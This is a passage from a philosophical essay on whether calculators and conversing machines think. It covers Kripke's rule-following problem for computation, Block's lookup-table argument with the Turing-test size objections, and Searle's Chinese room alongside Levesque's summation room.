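Rapaport prefers a different defence, which he credits to his colleague Stuart Shapiro. Cal links the numerals on its keys and display with data structures in its wiring, and the plus sign with an operation. But the binary code 0110 isn't the number six any more than the "6" on the key is. Rapaport admits that the internal structures are arguably numerals too, though he doesn't think this matters. If it does matter, Cal only connects one set of signs with another, much as a bilingual dictionary connects words with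 words.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, added that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them. A shopper who adds 36 and 59 and gets 94 instead of 95 may run out of money, but the same mistake makes no difference to a calculator. Dretske is right about the calculator, but people also work out many things that make no difference to them, and a bored child adding 36 and 59 in an exercise book is still adding. The requirement is more plausible if it applies to a thinker's symbols as a whole. A calculator would then fail because nothing it could display would matter to it.

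### Kripke on what a machine is computing

Dretske also held that a system has meaning only if it can get things wrong. He makes the capacity to misrepresent part of the definition in a 1988 passage that Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*. A calculator with a fault that loses every carry would answer 85 to 36 + 59. The user would call this a mistake, but every current would flow exactly as the damaged circuit makes it flow.

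The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this kind of case into a general problem for functionalism, which holds that being in a mental state depends on what the state does, not on what it consists of. He raised the problem in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one of the lectures in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

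The argument begins by asking what makes a physical process a case of multiplying, or of adding. The natural answer is that the machine gives the right result for any two numbers. No machine does that. Its memory is limited, it goes wrong now and then, and one day it stops. (Memory limits affect the two operations differently. Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can add but cannot multiply. If the digits arrive in order from the units, an adding machine has to remember only whether there is a carry, however long the numbers are.)

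Everything that a machine ever does will therefore fit more than one function. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some limit and zero otherwise, with the limit higher than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. For an eight-digit calculator the limit can be much lower. Define a counterpart of addition as follows:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 100,000,000

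*f*(*x*, *y*) = 0 otherwise

Nobody can key in a nine-digit number, so addition and *f* give the same result for every pair of numbers the calculator will ever receive. Its behaviour therefore gives no reason to say that it computes one rather than the other.

Kripke argued that malfunction is not a physical property, because a device malfunctions only in relation to a program it is supposed to carry out. A calculator that shows 85 is broken if it is supposed to add, but it works perfectly if it is supposed to add digits without carrying, in which case a calculator that shows 95 is broken. A physical description of the currents in both calculators does not determine which program either is supposed to carry out. On this view, the claim that the calculator would also give the true sum of larger numbers if it had room for them and never went wrong already assumes that it is supposed to add.

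The calculator's designers favour one interpretation of what it does, and in everyday life their intentions decide which interpretation is correct. A calculator that fell from the sky would have no designers whose intentions could decide this. Burgess thinks the same is true of a brain, unless a god designed it and has told people what it is for.

The wiring gives a partial answer. A machine that followed *f* for numbers of every size would have to check whether each number had reached 100,000,000, and no part of the calculator does this. But the calculator also has no circuits for a ninth digit, so the wiring doesn't determine what a larger version would do. It supports only the claim that the calculator adds numbers of up to eight digits, and even that claim depends on how the voltages are read. If high voltage stood for 0 and low voltage for 1, every AND gate would become an OR gate, which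 gives a 1 if either input is 1. Burgess notes that an object may carry out a given program when interpreted one way and not when interpreted another.

Philosophers have not settled how serious the problem is. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of what it means for a physical system to compute a function can meet Kripke's criticisms without circular reasoning. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, thinks that unless someone solves the problem, people may never know exactly what computers are. Letting users decide what a machine computes also raises the question of which user decides, which Buechner mentions but does not pursue.

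Kripke's argument supports Dretske less than it first seems to. It makes the calculator's adding depend on its designers, but under Hauser's rule a critic must apply it to people as well. A child has a limited memory, makes mistakes and will only ever add a finite number of pairs, so everything the child does will fit both addition and some variant that differs only for enormous numbers.

*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) treats the argument about machines as a corollary of Kripke's argument that the answers people are disposed to give can't explain what they mean by "plus". Someone who is sure that people really add can infer that something beyond their finite and fallible performance makes this true, but still has to say what it is and why a calculator could have it only derivatively.

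### Unity and the laptop called Sparky

A critic may object that Cal has only one ability, rather than that it lacks some particular feature. On this view, nothing thinks, or even calculates, unless it has enough different mental abilities that work together. Hauser treats this requirement as a milder version of Descartes's demand that reason serve in every kind of situation, and he allows that it may exclude Cal without excluding Helen Keller or anyone else.

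Hauser then imagines a laptop, Sparky, running a program that copies Cal's procedure exactly. If calculating requires a range of abilities, Sparky might calculate while Cal does not, even though both follow the same steps to reach 95. Hauser finds this odd. He borrows Dretske's remark that nobody denies a person the capacity to love because that person can't do differential calculus. He asks critics who insist on further abilities to explain how many calculating requires, which ones, and why those.

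Hauser says it is enough that a person could follow the procedure by hand and would be calculating in doing so, even if people normally use a different one. Someone could work through 0110 + 1001 on paper, but it is less clear that they would be calculating if nobody had told them the marks were numbers. Searle's argument about rules and understanding starts from a case like this.

Rapaport agrees that if Cal the calculator calculates, so does Sparky the laptop. But he doesn't think Sparky's word processor brings it any closer to thinking, because word processing may not be a mental ability and the laptop's programs have nothing to do with one another. He might call Sparky a thinker if all its programs shared their data and worked as a single system, so the connections between abilities matter more to him than their number. A child who gets 95 for a sum can check it by counting, notice that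 905 would be absurd and use the answer to pay for something. Cal can't set itself a sum or interpret the result, and Rapaport doubts that it knows what adding is.

### One sense of "thinks" or two

Rapaport concludes that Cal thinks in the minimal sense, because it has one mental ability, but not in the maximal sense. He compares the minimal claim to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense. Hauser had supported his use of "think" with a dictionary entry that lists conceiving, judging, reasoning, inferring and ten other activities. Rapaport replies that such a list defines thinking as all of these together. That is an unlikely way to read a dictionary, since an entry for "travel" might list walking, riding and sailing, and a person who does only one of these is still travelling.

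Hauser also argues that even the minimal claim contradicts serious philosophers, since Searle and Dretske deny that a calculator has any mental ability. He adds that if thinking in the maximal sense means roughly being able to pass the Turing test, then cats, dogs and chimpanzees do not think in that sense either, so anyone who excludes Cal on these grounds has to exclude Mary Jane as well.

Rapaport had said that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end and calculators near the other. Hauser's main reply is that if Cal and a person stand at different points on one scale, "thinks" must mean the same thing when applied to each. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both "contain water" in the same sense. He turns Searle's maxim, "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity," against such critics.

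Hauser is right on this point, because a difference in degree requires a shared property and so counts against a difference in meaning. Rapaport cannot use the scale to show that the word has two senses. Ordinary usage also gives Hauser some support about arithmetic. "The lamp and the student are both bright" sounds like a joke because "bright" means something different for each, but "the clerk and the calculator both added up the bill" does not.

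This does not show that Cal thinks even slightly. Chemists can test the glass and the lake separately and find water in each, without first assuming that the two differ only in amount. No comparable test has shown that the process in Cal's circuit is a small amount of whatever goes on in a person who thinks. Dretske would say that Cal's arithmetic is like a painting of a lake, which contains no water at all. Hauser has to rely here on his first premise, which is the one his critics dispute.

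Rapaport could also keep the single scale and still deny that Cal is a thinking thing. A toddler and a basketball player have height in the same sense, but only the basketball player is tall. "Tall" applies to people who exceed some standard, and "thinks" may likewise have a standard, one that cats meet and calculators don't. Cal and a person would then differ in degree, but "Cal thinks" would still be false in ordinary speech. Rapaport would need a reason for where he sets the standard, and the Turing test, which he chooses, sets it too high for cats.

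The comparison with water also fits the gradient argument badly. Litres measure both the lake and the glass, but Mary Jane's ability to find her bowl and Cal's ability to add have no common unit, and neither has the other's ability. Both might therefore think in Hauser's sense without there being any fact about which of them thinks more.

### From Cal to a slip of paper

Anyone who accepts Hauser's conclusion has to decide where thinking stops as devices get simpler. Rapaport tests this with a series of ever poorer calculators:

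- *Cal Jr.* can add but cannot subtract, multiply or divide.
- *MiniCal* can add 2 and 3 and nothing else.
- *MicroCal*, which he attributes to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other.
- *NanoCal* is a slip of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5".

Rapaport then asks about a book of mathematical tables, the printed text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia. By Hauser's reasoning Cal Jr. thinks, and Rapaport supposes that a consistent follower of Hauser would accept MiniCal too. He is tempted to say that the series crosses a boundary somewhere after MiniCal. He suggests that the boundary lies between dynamic systems, which are physical devices executing programs, and static ones such as texts and reference books.

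This is a principled boundary in the required sense, because thinking is something that happens, and a slip of paper merely stays as it is. The boundary also applies to people, since a preserved brain may keep much of its structure after death but no longer does anything with it. It explains why the paper reading "36 + 59 = 95" does not think even if the calculator does, and it lets Hauser hold that calculators think without having to say the same of paperweights.

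Being a running process can hardly be enough for thought, though. A music box runs a kind of program, set by the pins on its cylinder, but few people would say it thinks. Hauser can reply that a music box does not calculate, but he then has to explain which processes are calculations, and MiniCal shows how difficult that is. If a device answers 5 when given 2 and 3, its behaviour fits adding the numbers, multiplying them and subtracting 1, or answering 5 to everything. If that is the only sum it does, nothing in its behaviour makes it an adder, and its insides might be just a button wired to a lamp. Kripke's problem, which seems far-fetched for a calculator that handles 10¹⁶ pairs, is serious for MiniCal. The devices in the series may therefore stop calculating before the series reaches the cardboard.

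Rapaport compares these cases to the question of whether viruses are alive. People and amoebae are alive. Biologists once explained life by a vital spirit and now explain it by complicated chemistry. The chemical explanation makes viruses and crystals hard to classify, but it gives no reason to doubt that amoebae are alive. Similarly, uncertainty about whether MiniCal thinks is no reason to doubt that people think or to be certain about Cal.

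He also mentions that Cal might be less limited than it looks. If all thinking is computing, and arithmetic can express it, then a long enough sequence of ordinary sums on suitably coded numbers could reproduce any mental ability, including understanding language. Cal's gates could carry out each sum, but a person or program would have to choose and order the sums and keep the intermediate results. With a pocket calculator, the user has to do all of that.

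## A machine that looks up every answer

An engineer could replace a calculator's adding circuit with a lookup table, a store that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. For an eight-digit calculator, the table needs one entry for each of the 10¹⁶ possible pairs. The largest sum is 99,999,999 + 99,999,999 = 199,999,998. Since 27 bits can represent numbers only up to 134,217,727, each entry takes 28 bits, and the whole table takes

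10¹⁶ × 28 bits = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ bits = 3.5 × 10¹⁶ bytes,

or 35 petabytes. That would fill 1,750 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which a data centre could house.

To answer 36 + 59, the machine writes both numbers with eight digits and puts them end to end, giving 0000003600000059. It then goes to the entry with that number and displays the 95 stored there. Its outputs match the calculator's for every pair, including any error the calculator shows when a sum has nine digits. But no part of the machine adds. It doesn't carry from the units to the tens, and it doesn't use the entry for 36 + 59 to find 36 + 60.

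The difference shows up when the machine breaks or someone extends it. If a fault changes one entry from 95 to 94, the table gets only that sum wrong, but a circuit that loses its carries gets every sum with a carry wrong. Adding a ninth digit takes one more copy of the same few gates in the circuit, but it makes the table a hundred times larger. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

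Retrieval plays a part in ordinary adding too. A child who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 is looking up a stored fact, then using a rule to carry the 1. Between the child's method and the full table lie others, which store the sums of longer blocks of digits and carry from block to block:

| Digits in a block | Pairs to store | Blocks in an eight-digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 |
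| 4 | 100 million | 2 |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |

All four methods give the same sums. As the number of stored answers grows, the procedure gets shorter, and with eight-digit blocks the only step left is to find the entry.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a similar table for conversation to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view requires only the capacity, because a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, can think without showing it. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason, not cleverness, so his argument bears on whether machines think.

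Philosophers already knew that a perfect actor could fake pain without feeling any. It is harder to imagine anyone perfectly faking intelligence without having it, but Block set out to describe a machine that does this.

A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block supposes that a huge team goes through all of them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party talks sense. To give that party a consistent character, the team might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

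1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. If the interrogator asks for the sum of 36 and 59, the machine types 95 because someone on the team decided that Aunt Bertha would. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table must also store the timing of each reply, because a real aunt would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

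The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, since its written replies would be as sensible as a person's. Block nevertheless concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a member of the team thought of and stored. Block compared the machine to a chess player, Jones, who seems to be a genius until someone discovers that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

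For Block, the machine is unintelligent because it lacks sufficiently rich information processing. He says in a footnote that its echoing of other people is not the basic reason, although the comparison suggests it is. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no authors to echo.

Block called his position psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. The processing need not be human. Martians who behaved as people do but had differently organized minds would still be intelligent, and so might a machine equipped to learn and solve problems for itself. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing replies and leaves the others open. Block admitted that he could not say much about what the missing richness consists of, but replied that a definition of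 life that counts paper clips as alive is plainly wrong, even if nobody has a better one.

Block's boundary also applies to people. If human brains worked by retrieving recorded conversations, his argument would count against human thought, unless "intelligence" means whatever humans have. Block thought psychological evidence weighed overwhelmingly against this idea of the brain. For example, readers can object to his article without having had their objections stored in their heads beforehand.

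### Evidence without proof

In *The Turing test as interactive proof*, Shieber (2007) divides the argument that Block attacks into two premises. The first is that anything that passes the Turing test produces sensible replies, and the second is that anything that produces sensible replies is intelligent. Block denies the second. If his machine is possible and does not think, then neither sensible replies nor the capacity to produce them is sufficient for thought.

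Behaviour can still be evidence of thought. Block accepted that people normally judge intelligence by what a system does, and added only that these judgements can be wrong. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests for the same reason, but concedes that a robot with a large enough lookup table could pass some of them. One test it could pass is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue.

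The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same behaviour would be without thought. As a simple example, suppose that a pocket device gives correct sums, and a sceptic suspects that it only looks them up in a list. If the device has one terabyte of storage, it can hold at most 1/35,000 of the full table. If the sceptic picks pairs of numbers at random, the chance that the list contains the first sum is therefore at most 1 in 35,000, and the chance that it contains the first two is at most about 1 in 1.2 billion. Two correct answers make it very unlikely, though not logically impossible, that the device relies on a list.

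So correct sums are good evidence that the device adds, but weaker evidence that it thinks, because adding may not count as thinking. How strongly a machine's conversation suggests that it thinks depends on whether a machine could produce the same replies without thinking, by some method other than a lookup table.

### Whether the size of the table matters

Block's table would be too large for anyone to build. Block estimated, in a deliberately rough way, that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's test might use a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott allowed longer remarks and counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at a single turn and about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions in the whole conversation.

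Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute with 5 bits of information per word, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or roughly 100,000. He also assumed, very generously, that the universe could store one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than a proton. This gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits, or 2⁶¹⁰, so the longest conversation lasts

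610 / 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds.

A universe with ten times the radius would add less than a second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds.

Block anticipated the objection. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim even if nobody could build it. This answer works against anyone who defines thinking as the capacity to converse, but less well against Turing, who was reluctant to define thinking at all. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, whatever does well in the test thinks.

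Block also suggested that his machine might be physically possible. Matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, or a few tricks might shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or letting Aunt Bertha ramble. McDermott shows why such tricks change the example. Suppose the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine to repeat the name. Block's table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program that stores the name in a memory location needs only one branch, but it is now keeping track of something said earlier in the conversation. Nobody has shown that a few such tricks would let a program pass the test without also giving it serious abilities to use language and reason.

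Some defenders of the test therefore add the condition that the resources the machine needs to produce its replies must not grow exponentially. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) identifies this growth as the feature of the table a critic could object to. Block replied that the condition concedes his point, because it concerns how the machine produces its replies. He added that human brains might only postpone exponential growth long enough to get through a conversation, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude people. He also described a machine that avoids the growth by calculating the movements of every particle in someone's body, and doubted that it would think. He had similar doubts about a robot that works out what to do from a description of someone's psychological mechanisms, but later told Shieber that his claim about the robot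 went too far.

The objection from size therefore does not refute Block's conclusion, but it is a good reply to anyone who uses his machine to dismiss a real one. Pruss (2024) argues that people can know without any experiment that a machine could pass the Turing test, by considering the answers a typical person would give to each finite sequence of questions. But even if a machine could pass without thinking, it does not follow that a particular machine did. A judge who talks for an hour with a machine that fits in a building can be sure that it is not using Block's table. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but holds that passing a real test would still be statistical proof of more than memorization. He does not claim to answer every other objection to the test.

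### The people who wrote the table

Another reply is that the people who wrote the table did the thinking, so the table doesn't show that sensible conversation can happen without thought. McDermott starts with an actor who secretly types Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, which is cheating. If a vast crowd of actors instead prepares a reply to every possible next remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. The crowd could work two turns ahead, then three, and finally prepare the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people have written in this way.

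Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence. But he noted that the person at the other end of a radio hears the interrogator's questions, while the people who wrote the machine's table never do. The machine can therefore reply sensibly even if those people are all dead.

The reply explains why sensible conversation is good evidence that someone has thought about the subject. It doesn't support the claim that the machine thinks, because on this view the table's authors did the thinking, just as a person worked out the sum on a slip of paper reading "36 + 59 = 95". A table created by cosmic accident would have no authors, so nobody would have done the thinking. But such an accident is so improbable that it hardly weakens the evidence in ordinary cases.

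### Turning a thinking program into a table

McDermott's main argument doesn't rely on authors. He assumes that scientists could in principle write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, and he leaves aside whether the program would be conscious. An automatic process then rewrites the program in small steps, much as programming tools do to make code run faster.

The process creates a separate branch for every possible opening remark. Within each branch the remark is fixed, so the process can work out the program's reply and store it as text. It does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour runs out. The program then no longer needs its store of beliefs, because the stored replies already reflect every effect those beliefs could have had. The result is equivalent to Block's table. No step changes any reply, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which an intelligent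 program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table does too.

This is another version of the series argument, and it has the same weakness. A series of small steps can lead from something with a property to something without it. Someone could turn a calculator into an addition table by running its circuit on one pair of numbers at a time and storing each sum. At first the machine would add nearly every pair, later it would add half of them and look up the rest, and finally it would look up every sum. No single step would turn it from an adder into a table, but it would end up doing no addition, because the circuit would have done it all earlier, while filling the table.

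The same seems true of Aunt Bertha's program. To work out the program's reply to a remark, the process that builds the table has to carry out the program's reasoning about that remark, or something equivalent. If that reasoning is thinking, it happens during this process, and the finished table is a recording of it. McDermott describes the rewriting as mindless, but he had disqualified the actors' table because it was a recording of thought.

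He is more persuasive when he warns against judging a machine from a diagram of its replies. A tree of every possible remark and reply can describe any program that converses for an hour, including one that reasons, just as a list of 10¹⁶ sums can describe what an ordinary calculator does. Such a tree therefore doesn't show that a machine is stupid. Block's argument applies only to a machine that looks up stored replies.

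### Ranking by output and ranking by process

If Block is right, two systems can give identical outputs even though only one of them thinks, so ranking systems by output is not the same as ranking them by thinking. This is a problem for the gradient argument if having a mental ability just means giving the right answers. Block's machine would then rank beside Aunt Bertha and far above a cat. Because it would pass the Turing test, it would also come close to what Rapaport called maximal thinking.

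The addition table alone does not establish this. It shows that two devices with identical outputs can differ in whether they add, but someone who denies that calculators think can say that neither device thinks. Hauser holds that calculating is thinking, so he has to decide whether the table calculates. If it does not, he must accept that the calculator thinks and the table does not, though both give the same answer to every sum. If it does, calculating requires only finding a stored answer, and his premise that calculating is thinking becomes much harder to believe.

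Defenders of the gradient argument can instead rank systems partly by how they produce their answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes such a measure, which it calls intelligence density. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, the density is

log₂ *m* / (*m* × *b*).

The addition table scores 53 / (2.8 × 10¹⁷), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The paper's version of Block's machine covers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Its table has 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so it scores almost nothing however convincing its replies are. But a table with four one-bit entries scores 2/4, or 0.5, and it hardly thinks more than the other two. The measure separates compact systems from bulky ones, which is useful for detecting memorization, but it does not by itself show how much a system thinks.

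A ranking by process also need not have a sharp boundary between working out an answer and looking it up. The four ways of adding in blocks run from a small store with many steps to a huge store with one, and a real system may retrieve some answers and work out others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) restates Block's challenge for language models, which have memorized some of their training text. A model whose training text often included "36 + 59 = 95" might retrieve the answer or calculate it. The answer would be 95 either way, so finding out which it did requires testing it on sums that are unlikely to be in its training text or examining its internal workings.

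## A person who follows rules without understanding

Block's argument leaves open whether a machine with a better program would think. Searle intended his Chinese room to count against every program, however good. He asked what a person would understand after carrying out the program himself.

Others had already imagined a person doing a computer's work. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Turing wrote in 1948 of a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions that someone could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

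### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

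His thought experiment puts a person in the computer's place:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
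4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To them, his English and Chinese answers look equally good. But he knows the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

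In 1984 Searle set out the argument in three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes:

1. Programs are purely formal, because their rules apply to symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents, so their thoughts are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

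The Chinese room supports the third premise. In it, Searle does everything the computer does with the symbols and still does not know what any of them means. He made the same claim about arithmetic: a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will type "4", but it does not know that "4" means 4. He could therefore accept a full account of how a calculator adds 36 and 59 to get 95 and still deny that it understands them. In his view, his own adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

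Searle argued that formal rules cannot be enough for understanding, because a person could follow any such rules without understanding anything. He thought this was true whether the program draws inferences from a story or copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. For the brain program, he imagined the man turning taps in a network of water pipes, with one pipe connection for each connection between nerve cells. The system produces answers in Chinese, but according to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand them. A language model's rules operate on lists of numbers rather than Chinese characters, but a person could in principle do that arithmetic too.

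In practice, nobody could do a large language model's calculations by hand. A model with 100 billion adjustable values needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token if it uses all of them. A person doing one operation a second without a break would take more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Some critics think this slowness misleads people about Searle's Chinese room. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle had likewise slowed computation down until people no longer recognize it as understanding.

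The comparison removes a reason for denying that the program understands, because it shows that seeming to lack understanding doesn't prove a lack of it. But it gives no reason to believe that the program does understand. Physicists had measurements and a detailed theory connecting light with electromagnetism, while nobody has a comparable theory connecting computation with understanding.

### The systems reply

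The most common reply to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored Chinese symbols and the paper for intermediate results. Similarly, a person may understand English although no single nerve cell in their brain does.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, leave the room, and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either, because it would be only a part of the man.

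That last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of a cricketer whose brain may solve difficult equations so that he can catch a ball, though he could not solve them himself. The man who has memorized the rules might likewise contain something that understands Chinese, even though he does not.

The philosopher David Cole gives a reason to distinguish Searle from whatever might understand the Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Searle's example involves questions about a man in a restaurant, but a real conversation would include questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If someone asks in English, Searle describes himself. If someone asks in Chinese, the program's answers give a different height and breakfast. Cole adds that one program might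 answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. If anything understands the Chinese, it is therefore not Searle, and asking him whether he understands cannot settle whether anything does. The encyclopedia calls this the virtual mind reply, because it credits understanding to a mind that the running program creates.

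Searle had already considered that one man might contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. He argued that the only reason to say the Chinese system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also turns inputs into outputs and can be described as running a program, so anyone who accepts the systems reply would have to say that stomachs understand too.

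The stomach is a weak example because, unlike the room, it cannot hold a conversation. But Searle is right that the systems reply does not establish that anything in the room understands. It shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out such understanding. The third premise of Searle's argument therefore needs support other than what the man notices about himself.

Other critics of Searle accept that symbols alone are not enough and propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. This would give the computer the sort of connection with the world that Dretske said calculators lack. Searle answered that signals from the camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and that he would move the robot's arms without knowing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling papers is the wrong link between a camera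 and a symbol, and that some other link might be the right one.

### Levesque's summation room

Much of this dispute depends on Searle's imaginary rulebook for Chinese. The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought Searle's readers were too willing to imagine that someone could memorize the book and learn no Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he replaced Chinese with arithmetic, for which the book's contents can be specified exactly.

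In Levesque's summation room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their total. He uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. He turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues until he reaches a page with the total. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, even if he somehow memorizes the book.

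But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals. (The usual estimate is closer to 10⁸⁰, which would mean even more totals per atom.) A smaller book would not help, because one with 10²⁰ totals would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of including the total for a randomly chosen list.

Book B does the job in a few pages. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, labelled with the digits 0 to 9, and four procedures:

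- *PROC1* finds the entry for a pair of digits in the table. The entry for 6 and 9, for example, is 15.
- *PROC2* uses the table three times to combine one digit with a three-digit running total.
- *PROC3* repeats PROC2 for all twenty digits in a column.
- *PROC4* works through the ten columns from right to left. It writes down the last digit of each column's total and starts the next column with the digits that remain.

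The whole task takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 uses of a table with 100 entries. Suppose that the list contains 36, 59 and eighteen zeros. The zeros leave the running total unchanged, so the work in the last two columns goes as follows:

| Column | Starting total | After the digit from 36 | After the digit from 59 | Digit written | Start of next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 000 | 006 | 015 | 5 | 001 |
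| Tens | 001 | 004 | 009 | 9 | 000 |

The other columns contribute only zeros, and the person hands back 000000000095. The instructions never have to mention addition. Levesque still claims that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, because its method is close to the one schools teach.

Levesque does not object to using a table, and he would accept a larger one that handled the digits in blocks. He would say that a person was adding even if the table stored the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, as long as the person used it within a longer procedure. He cares whether someone could easily adapt the procedure to longer lists and longer numbers. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person found each total in a single step, Levesque would not say that the person could add.

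Levesque thinks no trick could work without being either a giant table or addition. Without a table of every answer, the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. Any procedure that does this for arbitrary lists is addition, however strange it looks. He cites a method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers, published in 1962, that takes roughly *n*¹·⁵⁸ steps instead of the school method's *n*². It looks quite unlike the school method, but nobody denies that it is multiplication.

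### From addition to Chinese

Levesque then returns to the Chinese room. A long conversation on any subject is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers. He argues that if no trick can produce the sums, it is absurd to suppose that one could produce the Chinese, so anyone who memorized a rulebook that let them converse in Chinese would know Chinese. He admits that nobody can yet describe such a book, and he says Searle must explain why Chinese would be easier to fake than addition.

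The argument works against anyone who pictures the room as a giant phrase book. It is less effective against Searle, whose man follows rules rather than looking up whole answers. For addition, Levesque can describe the alternatives to a table, and most people would agree that working through the columns is adding. Nobody can yet do the same for conversation. Ruling out tables shows that the book must contain some elaborate procedure, but not that carrying it out amounts to understanding.

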